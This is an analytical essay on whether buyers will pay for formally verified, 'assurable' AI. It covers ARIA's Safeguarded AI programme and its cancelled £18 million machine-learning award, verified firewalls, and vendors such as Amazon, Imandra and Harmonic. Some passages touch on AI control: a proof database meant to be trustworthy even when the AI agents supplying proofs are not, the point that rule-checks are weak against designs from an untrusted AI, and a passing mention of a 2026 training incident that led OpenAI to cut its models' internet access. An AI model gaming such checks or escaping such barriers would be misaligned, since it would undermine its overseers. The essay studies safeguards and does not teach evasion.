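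The argument depends on the supplier of a proof being able to earn much of its value. The supplier may not be able to, because a proof can be worth less to its buyer than to the public. If a blackout costs the public far more than it costs the grid operator, the operator may not pay for a proof that would be well worth having.

One of Dickson's own examples shows that engineers do buy more modest proofs. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a commercial tool to check the design of a computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. The tool searched every state the design could reach, so it could rule out design errors that tests might miss, but not a broken transistor or a failed parachute. Dickson cites figures suggesting that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Eliminating the software risk would then cut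 the chance of failure from 50% to about 40%. On a mission worth $2 billion, that would save $200 million on average, enough to pay for a lot of checking.

Nora Ammann, who now runs ARIA's programme, replied to such criticisms in early 2025 by pointing to existing or near-term uses of formal guarantees in passenger aviation, railways and autonomous vehicles. In railways, Line 14 of the Paris Métro has run without drivers since 1998, and its engineers proved about 27,800 mathematical statements about the safety-critical software. But the proofs don't cover faulty sensors or brakes that perform worse than specified.

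A proof from aviation comes closer to physical behaviour. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues studied ACAS X, the airliner relative of the drone system ACAS Xu. They identified the positions from which a piece of advice would provably keep two aircraft apart, if the pilot responds quickly and strongly enough and the other aircraft flies straight. They then found situations where the real system's advice conflicted with their theorem.

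These cases contradict Dickson's claim that there are no examples, but they fit his more careful prediction. He expected guarantees about rough approximations of physical behaviour over short periods, and Jeannin and colleagues proved guarantees of that kind. The cases show that proofs can be worth having for well-understood machines, but they don't show that assurable AI would beat black boxes, since neither involved replacing a neural network.

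### Too early, or too expensive?

Another critic, who had attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their proposal for guaranteed safe AI, called the idea "vaporware", a product that its makers announce but never deliver. A defender replied that the main papers were less than two years old and that ARIA's projects should serve as tests. That reply is fair for the new proposals but weaker against Dickson, because researchers have been proving things about programs since Alan Turing did so in 1949.

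Steve Omohundro blames this slow progress on programmers' habits. He cites the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024, which he says cost more than $10 billion. But the example also suggests that buyers tolerate unproved software even when its failures are very expensive. A supplier that pays for only a small part of the damage has little reason to pay for the proof.

Omohundro's stronger reply is that AI will make proofs easy to produce. In 2024 he cited experts' forecasts that AI systems would prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026. Rapid progress on short verified programs since then supports the general direction of those forecasts.

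Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proofs, but he thought the harder work came earlier, in describing the world mathematically and measuring its starting state. Proving that a new virus is harmless, for instance, might require a model of how it behaves in a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Ammann objected that a model can be cautious without being complete. She suggested that, to rule out infection, it might be enough to show that none of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. Such a test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and their value would be lost.

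The lack of examples in 2024 is weak evidence about software, because proofs have become much easier to produce since then. It is still fairly strong evidence about machines whose effects depend on human bodies or behaviour, because proofs about those machines also need models of the bodies or behaviour, which are still missing.

Omohundro also argued that engineers already have usable specifications for many physical products. Bridge designers follow detailed rules about loads and materials, and a computer could prove that a design obeys them. Another commenter replied that the rules work because designers want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could probably design one that obeys every rule and still falls down. A customer might pay for an automatic check of an honest engineer's work, but the same check would be worth much less on designs from an untrusted AI system.

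### ARIA cancels the machine-learning award

ARIA's £59 million programme was meant to provide the kind of example Dickson had asked for. One part would build mathematical tools, another would train AI to use them, and a third would apply the results to fields such as energy and medicine.

The programme's training part came closest to funding a separate kind of AI. ARIA planned to fund up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals, then give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation. In its call for the second stage, ARIA (2025) sought people who wanted to develop "an alternative R&D pathway toward safe and transformative AI". The award was for adapting models to the programme's tools, not for replacing neural networks with readable models.

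Dalrymple explained the cancellation in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025). Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the teams. Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and METR's measurements had also exceeded his expectations. He now thought that many of the skills the programme needed would "come online soon by default". ARIA's technology chief asked why they didn't just stop the selection, and its chief executive agreed.

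Later results support his forecast for programming and proofs. For example, Ganguly and colleagues' proof-writing system runs on a general commercial model. The forecast is less secure for the rest of the work, because AI systems still struggle to specify short programs, and a specification for an electricity grid would be much harder to write. ARIA may have been right to expect good provers without special funding, but good world models might take longer.

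### What happened to the rest of the money

The applications funding also changed. ARIA (2024) had invited product developers and users from safety-critical fields where AI was "currently too unreliable to be deployed at scale". It offered £5.4 million to ten teams for a first phase and planned £8.4 million for a second phase about a year later.

| Part of the programme | Original plan | Outcome |
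| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematical tools | Build tools for models, specifications and proofs | Wider scope and more money, including the £18 million |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit | Cancelled in November 2025 |
| Applications, first phase | £5.4 million for ten teams | Teams allowed to finish, with extensions possible for a few |
| Applications, second phase | £8.4 million | Planned call for physical systems dropped; focus moved to cybersecurity |

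ARIA had wanted to show a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot, on the assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. According to its programme page, the agency dropped the second phase because that assumption proved wrong and mainstream AI spread before the programme could put a provably safe system into use.

Ammann set out the new plan in May 2026. The tools are meant to let large groups of AI agents produce proofs that people can trust without trusting the agents. One idea is a shared database that accepts a new theorem only with a valid proof. Every theorem in it would be true, however unreliable the agent that supplied it, as long as the checking program and the basic mathematical assumptions are sound. Other tools are meant to help people review the specifications, for example by showing surprising cases that a specification allows.

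Cybersecurity comes first among the applications, and Dalrymple's leading example in the interview was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems now use the internet to send messages that once travelled along dedicated wires. Engineers might specify that the firewall lets a message through only if it comes from an approved device and nobody has altered it. A proof that the firewall meets this specification would cover every possible message, including those no tester thought of. The firewall would not stop an attacker who had taken over an approved device.

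An American military research programme called HACMS set a good precedent for this choice. It used verified components, including the seL4 kernel, in a helicopter and other vehicles, and they withstood sustained attacks by professional testers. Cost was the main obstacle to using the method more widely, and AI could reduce that cost. Ammann also expects AI to make cyberattacks more dangerous, which makes the work more urgent.

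By December 2026, ARIA was accepting proposals for verified security software at any time and reviewing them every quarter. Teams work in eight-week cycles and must state which attacks and assumptions their proofs cover. A separate group then tries to break each system, which should give better evidence than a proof alone because the group may find a weakness in the assumptions. ARIA expects to fund only a few projects this way.

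### What the change of course means for the penalty

ARIA's decision is evidence against paying for separate AI models to do assured work. People who strongly believed in assurance, and had money set aside for it, decided that general black-box models would probably be able to do this work sooner. A company considering building its own specialised model faces the same risk that a general model will overtake it before the product is ready.

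ARIA increased its spending on tools for proofs, so its change of plan is not evidence that assurance has little value. The new plan treats black-box AI and assurable software as complements. An opaque model writes a firewall and its proof, and the customer runs only the firewall. Better black boxes make such products cheaper, so progress in black-box AI can raise the value of assurable software.

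ARIA had also planned to show that a controller with proven limits could outperform uncertified ones in a complex physical system, and the change leaves that important claim untested. A verified firewall can't test it, because its competitors are conventional firewalls rather than neural networks. Ammann still hopes to reach energy, transport and medical devices later. She lists as an open question whether there will be another applications call in 2027, when the programme is due to end.

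### What the application teams could learn about demand

Work by the first-phase teams gives some idea of what potential customers want. One team, the start-up HASH, studied medicine supply chains. In 2025 it held more than 100 interviews with over 80 professionals at more than 40 companies about how they make decisions and what safety requires. It also built mathematical models of supply-chain processes. According to ARIA, the team identified promising uses and is working with industrial partners to test them.

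The interviews are a sensible way to find out where a guarantee might matter. In an early account of them, *AI Adoption in Biopharmaceutical Supply Chains*, Pickering (2025) notes that failures can leave patients without life-saving treatment. But a manager who describes a safety problem hasn't agreed to pay for a solution, and a company may join a publicly funded trial because it costs very little. A signed contract for a certified product at full price would be much better evidence that companies will pay for a guarantee.

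Ordinary AI is also moving into the same field. Pharma Manufacturing's *AI usage in pharma supply chain is moving from pilots to practical deployment* (2025) reports a survey of 100 senior supply-chain leaders in Europe and North America, which found that companies are moving from reacting to problems to predicting and preventing them. Industrial News' *AI usage moves from pilot to pillar, claims LogiPharma in new report* says regulatory uncertainty was a barrier for 58% of respondents and a skills shortage for 48%. LogiPharma, which published the findings, runs conferences for the industry.

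A proof wouldn't necessarily remove that uncertainty, because a company that doesn't know what the regulator will ask for can't know whether a proof will be enough. The company would also need people who can read the specification, so assured AI might make the skills shortage worse at first.

In its first call for the machine-learning award, ARIA (2025) estimated that full deployment in a critical field such as energy or health care would be worth billions of pounds. That estimate covers everything AI could achieve in the field. Crediting all of it to assurance assumes that black-box AI could achieve none of it, and the pharmaceutical survey suggests that it could achieve some.

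### Companies that sell assurance

Amazon Web Services sells one of the most accessible products of this kind, Automated Reasoning checks, which became generally available in August 2025. Suppose an airline wants to check what its chatbot tells passengers about refunds. The airline uploads its refund policy, and a language model turns the text into logical rules, which an employee can review. When the chatbot answers a passenger, a language model translates the exchange into the same logical form, and a conventional program checks whether the answer follows from the rules. If refunds require 24 hours' notice and the passenger gave ten, the program can reject an answer that promises a refund and identify the rule that the answer breaks.

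The logical step is exact, but the translations can contain errors. Amazon advertises verification accuracy of up to 99% for its product. Even at that rate, the checks would give 10,000 wrong verdicts in a million answers. That could be a great improvement for an airline's refund desk, but it is far more than the one failure in a million that Bloomfield and Rushby use as an example of assurance. The product also makes black-box chatbots easier to sell, so it raises the value that a fully assurable system has to beat.

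Imandra, a company founded by formal methods specialists, has worked with financial firms on more exact problems. *Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms* (2017), by its founders Grant Passmore and Denis Ignatovich, describes examples. One involves a share-trading venue, which has to rank the orders it receives. If order A comes before B, and B before C, then A should come before C. The founders translated the venue's published rules into mathematics, and their software found three orders that broke this principle. A regulator or a customer can check such a counterexample by hand. The product being checked was conventional software, as in much of the best evidence for proofs.

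Harmonic, an American start-up, develops AI that writes mathematical proofs in Lean. In 2025 it reported gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with proofs for five of the six problems. Anyone can check a Lean proof with free software, so this claim is easier to verify than most vendors' benchmark scores. In November 2025, investors put $120 million into the company at a valuation of $1.45 billion. The valuation reflects what investors hope customers will pay later and is weak evidence of current revenue. Harmonic also faces the problem Dalrymple identified, since general models have become very good at writing proofs.

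Two other companies offer designs that differ more from an ordinary chatbot. Logical Intelligence develops "energy-based" models, which score a whole candidate solution and adjust it to get the best score possible, whereas a chatbot writes its answer a piece at a time. The energy-based approach may suit puzzles and schedules with strict constraints, but a good score from a trained network doesn't prove that a solution is correct, so customers would still need a separate check. UnlikelyAI was founded by William Tunstall-Pedoe, whose earlier company contributed technology to Amazon's Alexa. It combines language models with symbolic reasoning for decisions in fields such as insurance. Its reasoning can follow explicit rules that an auditor can read, but as in Amazon's product, a mistake in turning ordinary language into symbols could still make the result wrong.

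Credit scoring, an older business, shows how much money a readable model can make. FICO took in about $920 million from its credit scores in its 2024 financial year. The scores work much like a traditional scorecard and come with reasons that lenders can use in refusal notices. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy a large share of American mortgages, long required lenders to supply FICO scores. FICO raised its wholesale price for a mortgage score from $3.50 to $4.95 for 2025.

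Not all of FICO's revenue is payment for assurance. Lenders also value a score that everyone else uses, and FICO keeps the exact formula secret. The price rise probably reflects the power of a required standard more than lenders' preference for readable models. It is still useful evidence, because anyone who sells assurable AI to regulated buyers may depend on such a requirement.

### Will buyers pay without being made to?

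*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers of trustworthy AI have no reliable way to prove its quality to buyers. It compares the AI market to economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which sellers of good used cars leave because buyers can't tell their cars from bad ones.

An invented example shows how this could happen to assured AI. An assured product is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 70 to make, while an ordinary one is worth 50 and costs 40. If buyers can't tell them apart and think 30% of products are assured, they will pay at most 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50, or 65. The assured product then sells at a loss and its maker leaves the market, even though the product is worth 30 more than it costs, compared with 10 for the ordinary one. A reliable certificate costing 10 would solve the problem, because the maker could charge up to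 100 for a product that costs 80.

The certificate helps only if buyers care enough about the difference. If the assured product were worth 75 to them, nobody would pay the 80 it costs with a certificate. Papakonstantinou and colleagues concede that price, convenience, speed or brand still drives many purchases, and that a label will have little commercial effect unless procurement rules, insurers, investors or regulators take it into account.

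Investors say they care about responsible AI, but many can't judge its quality. In a survey of 56 people who work in venture capital, cited by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Publishing more information may not help, because a company that describes its product's weaknesses gives competitors and lawyers material to use against it, and a rival that keeps quiet avoids that risk.

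The most encouraging precedent is SOC 2, an American standard for auditing how service companies protect customers' data. No law required it, but suppliers had to adopt it once large companies began to demand an audit before buying. The same could happen with AI. However, SOC 2 auditors examine a company's controls and don't ask for proofs that its software is correct, so AI buyers may also settle for something much weaker than assurance in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense.

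The certificates that Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose would not favour assurable AI either. Independent bodies would judge deployed systems by their real-world results, including whether people benefit. A black box with a good record could therefore earn a certificate, and a thoroughly proved program would not qualify if it helped nobody. Such certificates could even increase the assurance penalty, because they would make good black boxes easier to recognise.

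In June 2026, Connecticut's governor signed a law creating a pilot programme for independent organisations to check whether AI systems meet the state's safety goals. Virginia has considered a bill on similar organisations. Such laws could create steady work for auditors, but their effect on assurable AI will depend on whether the auditors accept test results. In Europe, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have been delayed to December 2027, so companies have less reason to buy evidence of compliance now.

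Security failures could also increase demand for assurable AI. Omohundro expected that operators of power grids and telephone networks would replace insecure systems only after a disaster forced them to. But OpenAI responded to its 2026 training incident by cutting off its models' internet access, not by looking for a different kind of AI. If other developers respond the same way, they may spend more on verified barriers around black boxes, similar to the firewall Dalrymple proposed.

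One commenter told Omohundro that nobody needed to wait for a disaster, because customers already pay for secure hardware that falls well short of provable security. They thought working examples would persuade people better than general principles, provided the proofs were affordable and the benefits clear. Amazon's verified authorisation engine is one such example, but Amazon has advantages that few buyers of AI share: it can state exactly which requests to allow, would suffer directly from the engine's mistakes, and can spread the cost over an enormous number of decisions.
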